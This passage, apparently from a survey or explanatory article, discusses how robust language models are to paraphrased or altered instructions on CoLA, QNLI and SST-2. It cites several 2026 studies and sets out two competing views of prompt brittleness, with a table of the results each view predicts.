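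Testing many instructions need not take many more model calls than testing one. To estimate the average for OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each item a randomly chosen paraphrase instead of running every paraphrase on every item. They repeated this 20 times, but even one pass would use many instructions with the same number of model calls as testing a single instruction.

### The three tasks in 2026

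No study from 2026 appears to have measured both clean and perturbed accuracy on CoLA, QNLI and SST-2 for the current leading models. Researchers still use the tasks for other purposes. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses CoLA and QNLI to evaluate a model design, and *IGU-LoRA* (2026) uses all three to compare fine-tuning methods.

The nearest equivalent is the August 2026 version of *aiXamine*, which covers more than 120 models, including GPT-5. It still tests robustness with AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, so it doesn't cover CoLA or altered instructions. Scores on altered items alone also don't show how much the changes reduce accuracy.

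It reports that training a model to imitate a stronger one in a particular way can lower its robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6, even though the architecture stays the same. A score of 2.6 is far below what guessing would achieve, so the model probably gave very few answers in the permitted form, as Dolly seems to have done on QNLI.

Two other studies address similar questions. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tests several model families on SST-2 after altering the solved examples in the prompt, using both original and altered test inputs. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) studies resistance to errors in prompts and includes QNLI. Its printed QNLI instructions give the answer options as "entailment" and "not_equivalent," but the task's second label is "not_entailment." A scoring program that accepted only the official labels would mark every correct negative answer wrong.

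In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), prompt design still affected results on unaltered SST-2 comments. With a basic prompt, a GPT model scored 91% and a Gemini model 85%. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised Gemini to 89% and left GPT at 91%. Gemini labeled 28% of the positive comments negative with the basic prompt and 19% with the example.

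### Two views and their predictions

One view is that larger models and better reasoning are removing the problem. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. On 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% whether it had no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. GPT-5 made so few errors that at most 3% of its results could have changed between any two of these prompts. In Meta's test, however, a persona lowered GPT-5's score by four points, perhaps partly because the model was set to minimal reasoning.

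The other view is that average losses are shrinking but individual answers remain unreliable. The brittleness scores and the results on all 16 tries support this view, and it describes most of the models tested so far better than the first view does. But the newest models are improving quickly. The score on all 16 tries rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on text-only families, so it can't be very unreliable on easy text. For the best models, the first view may already be nearly right on tasks like SST-2.

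Both views predict a PDR close to zero on the three GLUE tasks, as long as the new instruction still explains the task. They differ on what would happen to individual items:

| Task | If the problem is disappearing | If unreliability persists |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | The few errors fall on the same comments with every instruction | Comments with negation or mixed opinions change label |
| QNLI | "Entailment" works as well as "yes" as an answer word | Pairs with an unclear pronoun or a partial answer change label |
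| CoLA | The model accepts the same sentences whether the instruction says "grammatical" or "acceptable" | Borderline sentences change label, so the Matthews correlation varies |

Suppose a model averages 95% on SST-2 over ten instructions. It might classify 94% of the comments correctly under all ten if the first view is right, and perhaps 88% if the second is. CoLA results would be harder to interpret because some of the labels are disputed. On all three tasks, prior exposure to the data could make the first view look right when it isn't.
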